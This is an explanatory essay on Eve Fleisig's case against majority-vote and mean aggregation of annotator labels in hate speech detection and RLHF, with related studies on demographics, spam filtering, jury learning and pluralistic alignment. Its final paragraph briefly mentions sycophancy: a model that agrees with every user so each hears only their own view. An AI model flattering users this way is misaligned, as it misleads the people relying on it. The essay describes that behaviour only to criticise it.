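# Eve Fleisig's case against majority aggregation in AI alignment

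## Fleisig's argument and the terms it uses

Eve Fleisig is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing (the computing field that deals with human language) and the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). She and several co-authors argue against a routine step in building AI systems, in which developers ask several people to judge the same item and, when they disagree, keep only the majority's answer or the average. She argues that the disagreement is often real and patterned, and that the lost judgements often come from the people whom the system's mistakes would hurt most. Fleisig completed a doctorate at UC Berkeley in 2026 under Dan Klein, then joined Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) as a postdoctoral research associate.

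Fleisig's argument runs through five texts. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) deals with hate speech detection and presents a model that predicts how individual people will rate a text, where the usual model predicts only the panel's average. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett, Klein and Talat, 2024), a position paper, widens the subject to data labelling as a whole. Its title refers to perspectivism, an approach that treats differences between annotators, the people who label data, as information to keep. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) extends the concern to language models that learn from human preferences. It borrows tools from social choice theory, the study of rules for turning many people's preferences into one collective decision. *Responsible Language Model Design for Complex Populations* (Fleisig, 2026)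 is a dissertation that collects these papers, along with later work on other topics and a new introduction about aggregation in general. The shortest statement of the argument is the abstract of a talk that Fleisig gave at the University of Maryland as a third-year doctoral student. There Fleisig argues that annotators' disagreement often reflects real differences of opinion, and that this matters most for large language models because they perform many sensitive tasks for a diverse population.

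### From several judgements to one label

An annotator is a person who labels, rates or compares texts so that researchers can train or test a model on the results. In the main dataset behind the 2023 paper, five annotators rated each text for offensiveness, from 0 ("not at all offensive") to 4 ("very offensive"), and each annotator rated 20 texts. Developers usually reduce the answers for each text to one label and treat it as the ground truth, the correct answer that a model should learn to reproduce.

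Majority voting works well for a question with a clear answer. If five annotators answer a yes-or-no question and each independently mislabels 10% of the texts, their majority vote mislabels only about 0.9%. Fleisig and colleagues accept this in their opening sentence, which says that when nearly all annotators agree and the truth is clear, the few who disagree were probably not paying attention.

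Developers tend to do the reduction by majority vote for yes-or-no labels and by the mean for ratings on a scale. Fleisig and colleagues call both "averaging" in the position paper. Majority aggregation is a less confusing name for the pair, but the two rules discard different information, so an objection to one does not necessarily apply to the other.

In an invented example, five annotators rate a text 0, 0, 0, 1 and 4. The 4 comes from the only member of the target group, meaning the demographic group that the text stereotypes, demeans or attacks. If 0 counts as "not offensive" and anything higher as "offensive", the majority label is "not offensive", by three votes to two. The mean is 1, a single step above the bottom of the scale, so it reflects the 4 only faintly. Five annotators who all found the text slightly offensive and rated it 1 would produce the same mean, even though none of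 them was seriously offended.

A developer can also record the distribution instead of reducing the ratings to a single number: 60% of the ratings were 0, 20% were 1 and 20% were 4. This distinguishes the split panel from the mildly uneasy one, but it doesn't show who gave the 4. For that, the developer has to keep each rating together with some information about the person who gave it, which is more demanding than keeping a histogram and reduces the raters' privacy.

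Developers can't tell from the five numbers whether the person who gave the 4 was sincere or careless. They often guess from the pattern of answers, and drop annotators who repeatedly disagree with the rest. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three such filters in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, using two datasets in which earlier quality checks had identified the spammers. One had 19 spammers among 123 annotators who rated the safety of chatbot conversations, and the other had 40 among 207 crowdworkers who answered a survey about their work. The filters often removed sincere dissenters instead of spammers. They did best when they removed fewer than 5% of annotators. Beyond that, every filter moved the average label away from the sincere annotators' average.

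Most spammers gave answers that looked statistically like everyone else's, and those who did stand out tended to repeat one fixed answer, whereas the filters are designed to catch random clicking. So a careless annotator in the invented panel could easily be one of the three who gave a 0, having clicked 0 on everything. The evidence is thin, since only two of the 22 datasets that Fleisig and colleagues considered had both the individual answers and the known spammers that the test required. Still, it is enough to show that an odd answer to a contested question is a poor sign of inattention.

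### Human feedback and reward models

Developers use offensiveness ratings to train classifiers, which sort texts into categories. Chat models learn from people through a longer process, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see a prompt with two possible responses and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores how desirable any response to a prompt is. They then adjust the language model to produce responses with higher scores. By January 2025, RLHF had become the "de-facto standard" for fine-tuning language models, according to *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025).

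The reward model has to generalize far beyond the responses that annotators saw. Dai and Fleisig point out that each annotator judges only a small part of an endless space of prompts and responses, that only a few annotators see any given response, and that they may not represent the wider population. The standard procedure then gives each response a single score. A response that everyone finds passable can receive the same score as one that most people like and a few find degrading, much as the two panels above had the same mean.

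### The argument, premise by premise

Fleisig's case is spread over several papers with different aims. A reconstruction of it needs five premises.

1. People who understand a task can still disagree about the answer. In the position paper Fleisig and colleagues give two reasons why an item may have no single correct label. The task may be vague, as when annotators differ over whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird". Or reasonable people may grasp exactly what the task asks and hold different opinions. Clearer instructions can cure vagueness. They cannot cure a difference of opinion, and it is on such differences that the argument rests.

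2. Part of the disagreement is systematic. If dissent fell at random, a large enough panel would cancel it out. Fleisig and colleagues cite studies in which people's perception of racism varied with their own race and politics, and their own model predicts ratings better when it has information about the annotator. They are careful about how much they claim: only some dissenters, they write, are better informed or have more at stake than the majority.

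3. Aggregation favours whoever is most numerous in the pool. The annotators who are easiest to recruit are seldom a fair sample of the people a system will affect. The position paper cites a 2016 survey by the Pew Research Center in which US workers on Mechanical Turk, a large crowdworking site, were disproportionately white and young, and a 2021 study by Prabhakaran and colleagues in which aggregated labels agreed disproportionately with white annotators. Sheer volume counts too, because many projects set no limit on how many items one person may label, and a few prolific annotators can then dominate a dataset.

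4. The people affected often have a special claim to be heard. When a text may demean a group, Fleisig and colleagues argue, members of that group are typically well placed to judge it, because the harm would fall on them and because they are likely to know most about such harms from experience. This premise is partly moral. Measurements of who disagrees with whom cannot establish it alone.

5. Models trained on human feedback inherit the problem. Dai and Fleisig divide the learning of human preferences into two tasks: generalising from the choices people made to outputs nobody has judged, and deciding how to combine the choices when people disagree. RLHF research, they write, has dealt almost exclusively with generalisation. That would be reasonable if annotators did not disagree in any meaningful way, which is the assumption that the earlier premises attack.

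In the invented case, suppose that the target group makes up 10% of a large pool and that the developer draws five annotators at random for each text. The chance that a panel includes at least one member of the group is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The chance that it includes at least three, enough for a majority, is about 0.9%. So if all members found a text offensive and nobody else did, majority vote would label it offensive on fewer than one panel in a hundred.

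This is the same 0.9% as in the case of the careless annotators, because a one-in-ten error and a one-in-ten minority look identical in a vote among five. This parallel is inferred from the arithmetic and is not a result that Fleisig reports. Taking the mean suppresses the minority less. Over many texts, it gives the group about a tenth of the weight, in line with its share of the pool, so its members' ratings do move the label, though seldom far. Whether a tenth is too little depends entirely on whether the people affected deserve more than a proportional say.

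On the remaining 59% of panels, no member of the target group rates the text, so keeping every individual rating cannot preserve that group's views. For that reason, the position paper also gives advice on recruitment, such as drawing extra annotators from groups that would otherwise be scarce.

### What follows from the premises

Fleisig concludes that a majority label can be wrong or can hide a real split of opinion, so developers should keep individual judgements and choose openly whose judgement counts.

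The two possibilities joined by "or" rest on different assumptions. A majority can be wrong only if a better answer exists, which the target group may be in a position to know, whereas a real split may leave no correct answer. The title *When the Majority is Wrong* fits the first possibility better, and the position paper's statement that "sometimes, there is no ground truth" fits the second. Fleisig does not have to settle which is more common, because a label of "not offensive" could come from a mistaken majority, a real split or plain consensus, and a developer who has kept only the label cannot tell which produced it.

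Fleisig and colleagues base the advice to choose openly on a separate argument, that an unstated rule is hard to contest even when its results are plainly unfair. Using majority vote is already a decision to count every annotator's judgement equally, and developers tend to adopt it by default. Fleisig and colleagues do not say that equal weight is always mistaken. When a community sets its own norms, they write, the views of all its members are important, whereas a medical labelling task needs people with medical training.

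In the introduction to her dissertation, Fleisig describes language models as a combination of prediction and aggregation, and calls aggregation "the powerful simplifying assumption that allows accurate prediction to occur." Many documents feed into one response, and feedback from many users shapes one model. Without this simplification, a single system could not learn from a messy world. Fleisig does not reject aggregation as such, but she lists drawbacks, including the question of who gets credit or pay when many people's work goes into one model, and what is lost when people disagree and the model can give only one answer.

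Some apparent conflicts are also avoidable. The position paper notes that if one annotator prefers a response because it is free of discrimination and another prefers its rival because it is short, a response that is both might satisfy them. A developer who had recorded only which response won would have no reason to look for one. Other conflicts remain. In the invented case, somebody still has to decide whether to leave the text up or take it down, and the five ratings do not settle that by themselves. For such cases, the 2023 paper proposes only that when the target group's predicted ratings differ from the majority's, the system can flag the text as possibly mislabelled or send it to a human moderator.

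## How far annotators' identity explains their disagreement

If majority aggregation favours the largest groups of annotators, majority labels should match some groups' answers better than others'. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, tested this on 14,071 texts that 1,481 people had labelled for sentiment (how positive or negative a text is). They compared each person's labels with the majority labels using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. White annotators averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Differences by gender and by political affiliation were not significant.

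The racial gap is real but small compared with the variation within each group, where the standard deviation was about 0.26. If agreement scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen white annotator would match the majority better than a randomly chosen Black annotator only about 55% of the time. About a third of annotators, more than 450 people, had very low agreement with the majority label. So the majority label represented many people poorly, and race accounted for little of that. Fleisig and colleagues attribute the gap to the shortage of Black annotators in typical pools. This is plausible, but Prabhakaran and colleagues measured the gap and not its cause.

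### Predicting each annotator's rating

In their 2023 paper, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein tested whether information about an annotator helps a model predict that person's ratings. It should help if people disagree in a patterned way, but not if they disagree at random.

The ratings came from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), for which Deepak Kumar and colleagues had 17,280 people rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five annotators rated each comment. They also gave their demographic details and answered a short survey about which kinds of site they used, whether they had seen or been targeted by toxic comments, and whether they thought such comments were a problem.

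Fleisig and colleagues built their model from two modules. The first predicts one annotator's rating of one text on a scale from 0 to 4. Its input is a sentence summarising the person's survey answers, a sentence giving their demographics (for example, a white woman aged 55 to 64 with a bachelor's degree) and the text. They started from RoBERTa, an existing language model, and trained it on each rating separately, so five people's ratings of a comment gave five training examples instead of one average.

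The second module predicts the target group. Fleisig and colleagues trained another language model, GPT-2, on texts that annotators had labeled with the groups each might harm. Given a new text, it produces a list of groups, which the system matches against the annotators' demographic descriptions. If the text demeans Hispanic people, the system selects the Hispanic annotators and uses the first module's predictions for them to estimate the target group's view.

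The baseline model received only the text and learned to predict the average rating. The figures below are mean absolute errors (MAE), the average distance between predicted and actual values, so lower is better.

| What the model predicts | Text only | Text, demographics and survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| Each annotator's rating | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Average rating of a text | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Variance among a text's annotators | 1.16 | 0.78 |
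| Each target group member's rating | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Target group's average rating | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The first row is the most informative, because information about the annotator would not have cut the error by 22% if disagreement were pure noise. The 33% improvement on variance is less impressive than it looks, because a model that receives only the text must predict the same rating for all five annotators, and therefore no variance. Fleisig and colleagues call the improvement on the average rating unsurprising, since their model had information about who rated each text and the baseline did not.

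Predicting a group's ratings does not prove the group right, since a model could predict the ratings of a badly mistaken group just as accurately. The result supports the premise that disagreement is systematic, but it neither strengthens nor weakens the target group's special claim to be heard.

Fleisig and colleagues also don't report how often members of the target group disagree with the majority, a number that readers might expect from the paper's title. They write only that these members "often differ" from the majority. They don't report how many texts their system would flag for a second look, or how many of those flags would be justified. When they checked the second module by hand on 100 texts, it named exactly the right groups for 58 and was at least partly right for 81. Some of the ratings that the table attributes to the target group may therefore come from people outside it.

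### Demographics and attitudes

Annotators' demographics alone reduced the error in predicting individual ratings from 0.88 to 0.79, and their survey answers alone reduced it by the same amount. Fleisig and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of facts that would match the full demographic profile. Three were enough: the annotator's race, the types of social media they used, and whether they thought toxic posts were a problem. Of these, only race is a demographic fact in the usual sense.

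The contribution of each fact is harder to determine. The authors rank the opinion about toxic posts as the most useful single feature and race as the second. But a model with the opinion alone had an error of 0.87 and a model with race alone had 0.88, so neither did appreciably better than the text by itself. Models with only gender or only political leaning did worse, at 1.0. Extra information shouldn't make predictions that much worse, and the authors report no margins of error, so the ranking may partly reflect chance in training. The opinion is also close to what the model predicts, since people who consider toxic comments a serious problem would be expected to rate comments differently from people who don't.

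In *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024), Jaggi, Murali and colleagues, including Fleisig, asked whether a developer needs people's demographics at all. They used the same dataset and four newer language models. They trained a separate model to guess each annotator's demographics from the survey answers and past ratings, then compared predictions made with the guessed demographics against predictions made with the true ones. For three of the language models, the guesses did almost as well, with errors of 0.70 against 0.69, 0.74 against 0.72, and 0.67 against 0.66. For the fourth and most accurate model, the true demographics had a clearer advantage, with an error of 0.61 against 0.66 for the guesses.

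Jaggi and colleagues conclude that demographics may add little to what survey answers already capture. In their results, three of the models did just as well without any demographics, true or guessed, once they had the survey answers and past ratings. The best method for guessing demographics got race right only 47% of the time and gender 63%, and it was close to random for some other traits. This suggests that guessed demographics worked as well as true ones partly because the true ones had little to add.

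Fleisig and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper that a survey can replace demographics for predicting a rating, but not for finding out whether an annotator belongs to the group that a text attacks. Their argument depends more on knowing group membership than on predicting ratings.

### Groups and individuals

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) raised a more basic objection in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*. The ecological fallacy is inferring an individual's behavior from the average behavior of their group. White annotators may on average be more likely to rate African American English as toxic, but that doesn't mean a particular white annotator will.

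They tested this on 5,002 annotators from the Kumar dataset. Their baseline model already had a separate output layer for each annotator, trained on that person's ratings. They then added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age band, education level or sexual orientation, one attribute at a time. As a control, they randomly shuffled people among the groups. The real groups gave no significant improvement over either the baseline or the shuffled groups.

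This finding conflicts with the 2023 model less than it seems to. Orlikowski and colleagues asked what group membership adds when a model already has a person's past ratings, whereas Fleisig and colleagues asked what it adds when the model has only the text. Orlikowski and colleagues also left out race and politics and considered only one attribute at a time, which they acknowledge may be too coarse.

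Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) addressed that last point in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, using the Kumar data again but with all the demographic attributes combined, including race, politics, religion and income. They scored models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed toxic texts and false alarms. A model with a separate output for each annotator reached 0.54, and their best demographic model reached 0.65. They argue that the earlier design failed because about 20 ratings per person are too few to train a separate layer for each annotator.

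But a detailed enough profile can identify a single annotator. If a dataset contains only one Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, a model can learn that woman's habits from her other ratings without learning anything about Hispanic women. Zhang and Çöltekin used separate texts for training and testing but didn't separate the annotators, so their result can't rule this out.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing annotators' demographics helps a language model predict their ratings. They combined five datasets on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment, with 2,614 annotators, and trained the model with either each annotator's age, gender, race and education or an arbitrary ID number. Demographics improved predictions for annotators seen in training, but the ID number improved them much more. For new annotators,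 demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone. Among annotators seen in training, demographics helped mainly with people whose combination of traits was unique and gave no consistent gain for those who shared a common profile.

The 2023 model may also have been recognising individual annotators. More than 91% of the combined survey and demographic profiles were unique to one annotator. Fleisig and colleagues divided the data by text, so if the division was random, a typical annotator in the test set had about 18 other ratings in the training set. They report no test on new annotators. ID numbers made their model slightly worse (0.92 against 0.88), but this may not rule out that it recognised individuals. They suspect that it simply makes poor use of arbitrary numbers, and an earlier system by Gordon and colleagues gained a great deal from IDs on the same data.

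The three-fact model is better evidence for a shared pattern. Each combination of race, opinion and social media use covered 31 annotators on average, with a standard deviation of 142, so a few combinations must have been very large. These figures imply that the average annotator belonged to a combination of about 680 people. Such a common profile would do little to identify an individual annotator, yet the three facts still reduced the error from 0.88 to 0.79, about half of the full model's improvement. This is an inference from the published figures, and a test on new annotators would be more convincing. Orlikowski and colleagues discuss the conflict with the 2023 paper but leave it unresolved. They had no data on attitudes, so they could not test the combination that worked best for Fleisig.

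Both sides' results support keeping individual ratings. If a person's past ratings predict their future ones, the disagreement is not random, whether or not it follows demographic lines. In *Beyond Demographics*, models given annotators' ID numbers also came closer to the real spread of ratings on contested texts. As a middle course, *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) proposes grouping annotators by how they label instead of by who they are. Models trained on these groups outperformed both majority vote and separate models of each annotator.

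The results give less support to the idea that members of a demographic group share one view that a model can infer from their traits, and Fleisig and colleagues don't hold that idea. In their position paper, they treat demographics as one of several causes of disagreement, along with task difficulty, annotators' skill and cognitive biases. The wording of the question also matters. In an experiment they cite, people were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited.

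### When the text concerns the annotator's own group

Fleisig is most concerned with cases in which a text attacks a group and members of that group read it, and averages over thousands of miscellaneous comments may hide these cases. Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) say they would expect group information to help more in such cases, and cite work by Goyal and colleagues in which LGBTQ annotators found homophobic content more toxic than other annotators did. In Kumar and colleagues' data, the odds of flagging a toxic comment as sexual harassment were about 1.6 times as high for LGBTQ+ annotators as for others, while belonging to a racial minority made no difference to that judgement.

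The pattern doesn't always hold. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found no significant difference between women and men in how they labelled tweets for sexism. Ethnicity mattered more, and Black annotators' odds of calling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those of white annotators. Yet differences between the tweets themselves accounted for 92% of the variation in labels, which left 8% for demographics and unexplained error together. Both findings can be true because a trait can make a large difference on borderline tweets and still explain little of the total variation when most tweets are easy to label.

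Annotators' politics can also matter. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), annotators of US election posts disagreed most about which posts counted as speculation, and political ideology was the demographic trait most strongly associated with that label. The association was still modest (0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1), and most of the other associations were weaker.

These studies support a limited version of the second premise. Groups differ, but how much depends on the task and the trait, and a developer can't assume that the target group will be the one that dissents.

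### Carelessness

The 2025 study of spam filters found that spammers are hard to pick out by their answers alone, partly because of how the filters work. This complicates one defense of majority vote, that much dissent is spam.

The three filters in Fleisig and colleagues' study all rely on agreement in some form. One averages each annotator's Cohen's kappa with every other annotator. CrowdTruth also scores people by their agreement with others, but allows for ambiguous items. MACE assumes that each item has a true answer and estimates the probability that each annotator is giving it. Fleisig and colleagues ranked the annotators by each score, removed the lowest and counted how many people each filter classified correctly.

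Removing nobody works surprisingly well, because it classifies every sincere annotator correctly, and sincere annotators make up about 85% of people in the chatbot safety data and 81% in the survey of crowdworkers. No filter beat it in the survey. In the safety data, MACE and the kappa filter beat it only when they removed fewer than 10% of annotators. All three filters worked well on artificial spammers who clicked at random. The kappa filter and CrowdTruth failed on both datasets when the artificial spammers always gave the most common answer, because such spammers agree with others fairly often in a contested task.

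The study did not measure how much dissent is sincere. Its list of known spammers is also uncertain because it relies on earlier researchers' manual checks, attention tests and records of how annotators worked.

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked for carelessness in a different way. They used HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts in which three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that led to their choice. Annotators disagreed on about half of the posts. On 405 (42.6%) of the 950 contested posts in the test set, they split only between "hate speech" and "offensive".

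The authors take this concentration as a sign that people draw the line between offence and hatred in different places. By itself it is weak evidence, because unclear instructions about two neighbouring categories would produce the same splits. The words annotators highlighted are stronger evidence. Pairs who disagreed about the label overlapped in their highlighting about as much as pairs who agreed (0.59 against 0.57, where 1 means identical words), and some disagreeing pairs marked exactly the same words. If dissenters had misread the posts, they should have highlighted different words from everyone else.

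That makes inattention an unlikely explanation for most of these splits. But Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three annotators per post are too few to separate real differences from noise, since a two-to-one split may come from one person's misreading. HateXplain also has no demographic information, so they can't tell whether the annotators who labeled posts differently belonged to different groups.

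Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, studied polarised ratings, those that cluster around separate answers, in four datasets that included Kumar's. Race and gender were consistently linked to the polarisation. But many Kumar comments remained polarised under every possible grouping of their annotators, which the researchers attribute to the small number of ratings per comment. They estimate that about 20 annotators per comment would usually be enough to trace a split to particular groups. The data behind the 2023 model have only five per comment, so they can show that groups differ on average but will seldom show whether the target group as a whole disagreed with the majority about a particular comment.

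## Whose judgement should count when annotators disagree

A developer who could predict every annotator's rating would still have to choose a label. Fleisig gives two separate reasons for listening to the target group. Its members would bear the harm, and they probably know most about it.

The same people usually have both the stake and the knowledge, but not always. A post might contain a coded slur that circulates on a few forums. A member of the targeted group who has never met the term has a stake in the decision but can't recognise the insult. A moderator from outside the group who has deleted the slur for years recognises it immediately but has much less at stake. If knowledge is what matters, the developer should ask the moderator, but if stake is, the developer should explain the term to the member and ask them.

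In her talk abstract, Fleisig calls target group members "relevant stakeholders", which suggests that their judgement should count because they have a stake in the outcome. But much of the evidence cited in the 2023 paper is about what annotators know, and outsiders can learn some of that. Sap and colleagues found that annotators were less likely to call text in African American English offensive when told its dialect or that its author was probably Black. Waseem found that inexperienced annotators labelled more items as hate speech than experienced ones did. Better-informed annotators may therefore object to less, so a developer who consults them shouldn't assume that moderation will become stricter.

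A text can also set two groups against each other, for example by claiming that members of one minority routinely attack members of another. Both groups then have a stake and relevant experience. Fleisig acknowledges that such texts are harder to analyse in her framework, and her model combines all the groups that a text targets into one. If three annotators from the larger group rate the text 0 and one from the smaller group rates it 4, the combined average is 1, so averaging within the target group again hides most of the smaller group's objection.

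It is also difficult to decide whose judgement should count by asking who has a stake, because moderation decisions affect people outside the target group too. For example, a platform that wrongly removes a post harms the person who wrote it. The target group's risk of harm gives it a strong claim to be heard, but other people affected by the decision also have a claim.

### Distance from the average and prejudice

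Developers often describe annotators who disagree with the rest as biased. In the position paper, Fleisig and colleagues argue that this confuses statistical bias, which is the distance between an estimate and the true value, with social bias, which is prejudice against a person or group. If a developer treats the panel's mean as the truth, an annotator far from the mean is statistically biased by definition, but not necessarily prejudiced.

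Suppose four annotators unfamiliar with African American English rate a friendly greeting 2 for offensiveness, and a fifth, who speaks the dialect, rates it 0. The mean is 1.6, so the fifth annotator is furthest from it and looks the most biased, even though any prejudice is in the mean. Fleisig and colleagues cite a study by Kapania and colleagues in which machine learning practitioners had trouble telling minority opinions from noise and rarely recruited annotators for their lived experience.

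The distinction is not a reason to trust outliers in general. A bigot who rates every slur 0 may also be far from the mean. The position paper suggests ways to check quality without penalising dissent, such as testing whether annotators agree with their own earlier answers, or including items so clear that nobody could reasonably disagree about them. These checks can catch carelessness, but a bigot may be attentive and consistent. Somebody has to examine the reasons behind the ratings to tell an informed outlier from a prejudiced one.

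Fleisig and colleagues also want developers to treat lived experience as a form of expertise, alongside formal training and measurable skills such as fluency in a language. Xu and Jurgens (2026) point out in *Beyond Consensus* that true experts may be outnumbered on complex tasks, in which case a majority vote can overrule them. The usual mathematical defence of majorities, Condorcet's jury theorem, assumes that each voter is independently more likely to be right than wrong. If five annotators each have a 60% chance of being right, their majority is right about 68% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, because most of them miss the same kind of insult, the majority is right only about 32% of the time. With 101 such annotators the figure falls to about 2%, so recruiting more people like them makes the label worse.

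The position paper describes a range of labelling practices from "democratic", where everyone's view counts equally, as for community norms, to "expert-driven", where developers consult only some people, as for medical labels. Offensive text is difficult to place on this range because judging it involves both social norms and specialised knowledge. There is no equivalent of a medical licence for that knowledge, so developers would have to use group membership as a rough sign of experience, even though membership predicts an individual's judgement poorly. Fleisig and colleagues advise developers to choose openly where a task belongs on the range, but they don't offer a formula for deciding.

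### Choosing a jury

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a system that requires developers to choose explicitly whose judgement counts. A developer specifies the make-up of an imaginary jury, usually of twelve people, by characteristics such as race, gender and politics. The system finds annotators in the dataset who fit, predicts how each would rate a new comment, and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and reports the median result. A developer can also reserve seats for the group that a comment concerns, so that more women judge comments about women.

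The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for the Kumar data and could analyse the choices of 16. The annotators behind the original labels were 74% white, whereas the moderators gave about three-quarters of jury seats to non-white members, 2.9 times their share among the annotators. On average, these juries changed 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions about whether a comment was toxic. The changes tended to be on more divisive comments. Pairs of annotators disagreed 46% of the time on comments whose label changed and 37% of the time on the others.

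The moderators' explanations largely match Fleisig's two reasons. Seven mentioned a group's relevant experience or knowledge, six mentioned its history of marginalisation or harm, and four mentioned that the sample comments targeted it. But the experiment doesn't show that the new decisions were better. Gordon and colleagues claim only that the procedure is fairer, and warn that a developer who selects racist jurors will get a racist model. They recommend publishing each jury's composition and letting outsiders try other compositions. They compare the resulting debate to a Batson challenge, in which a party to a US court case objects that a juror was improperly removed.

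Fleisig worries that the person who picks the jury may not recognise whom a text targets, or may choose jurors who confirm their own opinion. Her model therefore identifies the target group automatically. This removes one source of bias, but it also hides the software writer's decision to give the target group's view special attention. The two systems can work together, with the model suggesting a group and a person deciding how many jury seats it should have.

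Both systems predict people's ratings instead of asking them, which risks tokenism. A jury may appear to include four Black women when no Black woman has read the comment. Gordon and colleagues model individuals and show how each juror compares with the rest of their group, so that no juror seems to speak for the whole group. Fleisig also predicts how much a target group's members will disagree, and says that such modelling cannot replace adequate representation. She recommends using it to identify texts for which to collect more ratings from a community or let its members decide. But labelling abuse can burden the people it targets, and members of a persecuted group may not be safe identifying themselves to a researcher.

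A jury's make-up is only part of the choice, because the developer also needs a rule for combining its votes. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe a family of rules with an adjustable aversion to inequality, α. If u is how satisfied each of n people is with a decision, the overall score is

W = ((u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n)^(1/(1−α)).

At α = 0 this is the ordinary mean. As α increases, the least satisfied people count for more, until only the worst-off person matters. Take the two invented panels, one with offensiveness ratings of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 4 and the other with five ratings of 1. Let satisfaction with leaving the text up be 4 minus the rating. At α = 0 both panels score 3. At α = 0.5 the first panel drops to 2.4 while the second stays at 3.

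A rule like this gives some protection to people with a lot at stake, even if the developer doesn't know which group they belong to. It also gives more power to a careless annotator who clicks 4, and it assumes that one person's 4 means the same as another's, which Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge may be false.

### What annotators are for

Whether a majority should prevail depends on why the developer consulted annotators. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority to decide on the public's behalf, like a small legislature.

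| Annotators' role | Whom to recruit | What to do with a split | Example task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Majority label is usually enough | Tone of a chatbot |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Majority label is usually enough | Medication doses |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Keep the proportions | Offensiveness |
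| Authority | A random, representative sample | Majority rule is a starting point, but fairness may require something else | Political controversy |

Fleisig's argument doesn't apply to a developer who openly wants the model to extend the developer's own judgement. Coyne cites OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, in which the researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and had selected annotators partly for agreement with them. On that view, a dissenting annotator has misjudged what the designers want. Someone could object that a company shouldn't impose its preferences on millions of users, but they would be objecting to the model's role rather than to how the labels are aggregated.

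The knowledge reason applies when annotators serve as sources of evidence. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the theory that people's social position affects what they can know, to argue that often only the people in a situation can anticipate how a decision will harm them. If so, a wide range of experience matters more on a panel than proportional representation.

The stake reason is harder to fit with Coyne's account. Coyne's annotators have authority because they represent the whole population, and a target group is only part of it. Coyne allows, though, that small minorities may deserve more influence than their numbers give them. Coyne also notes that the case for holding losers to a majority decision is strongest when they vote on many issues and can expect to win some. A target group that makes up a tenth of the annotators has little reason to expect that, because it will be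 in the minority on every text about itself.

Coyne classifies jury learning as authority, though the jurors are hand-picked rather than randomly sampled from the public, and moderators often chose them for their knowledge. Mixing the roles isn't necessarily a mistake, since people may accept a court's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are chosen at random.

For offensiveness, Coyne recommends gathering evidence about community standards and preserving the proportions of differing judgements. This agrees with Fleisig about preserving disagreement but leaves open which community should set the standard. A group that makes up 10% of the population would get 10% of the say if the chosen community is the general public, but all of it if the community is the group under attack and they are that group. A developer might do better to ask separate questions, in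 line with Coyne's advice to split annotation into distinct dimensions. A representative sample could judge whether most people would find a text offensive, while people who know about the harm to a particular group could judge whether the text is likely to cause it.

### One answer or several

A chatbot can often avoid choosing a single winner. Sorensen and colleagues define three ways in which a model can be pluralistic.

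An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers, either as a set or combined in one response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to respond this way. Somebody still has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a poor decision can give a baseless view the same standing as a sound one.

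A steerable model answers from a perspective that someone specifies, such as a culture or a moral theory. Sorensen and colleagues list the 2023 model as steerable because it can predict a chosen group's ratings. They warn that broad categories can reduce people to stereotypes.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 10% of the population considers a text offensive, the model calls it offensive one time in ten. That preserves the minority's share of opinion but doesn't protect its members in the other nine cases. Sorensen and colleagues found that alignment training usually moved models' answers further from the spread of human answers. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from Americans' survey answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where 0 means an identical spread.

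Personalisation, which *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts as a type of steering, gives each user a different model instead of choosing one view for everyone. Fleisig and colleagues argue that this replaces the question of whose view should prevail with the question of when a model should adapt. It helps to match a scientific explanation to a student's level, but not to support misinformation that a user already believes. Personalisation is also a poor remedy for harms that involve other people, since a filter that hides a slur from its targets still leaves it visible to anyone it might encourage.

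Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, add that a model that agrees with every user is not pluralist, because each user hears only their own view even if the model expresses every opinion across a million conversations. They want models to point out when a question is contested, and to change position in response to reasons instead of pressure.

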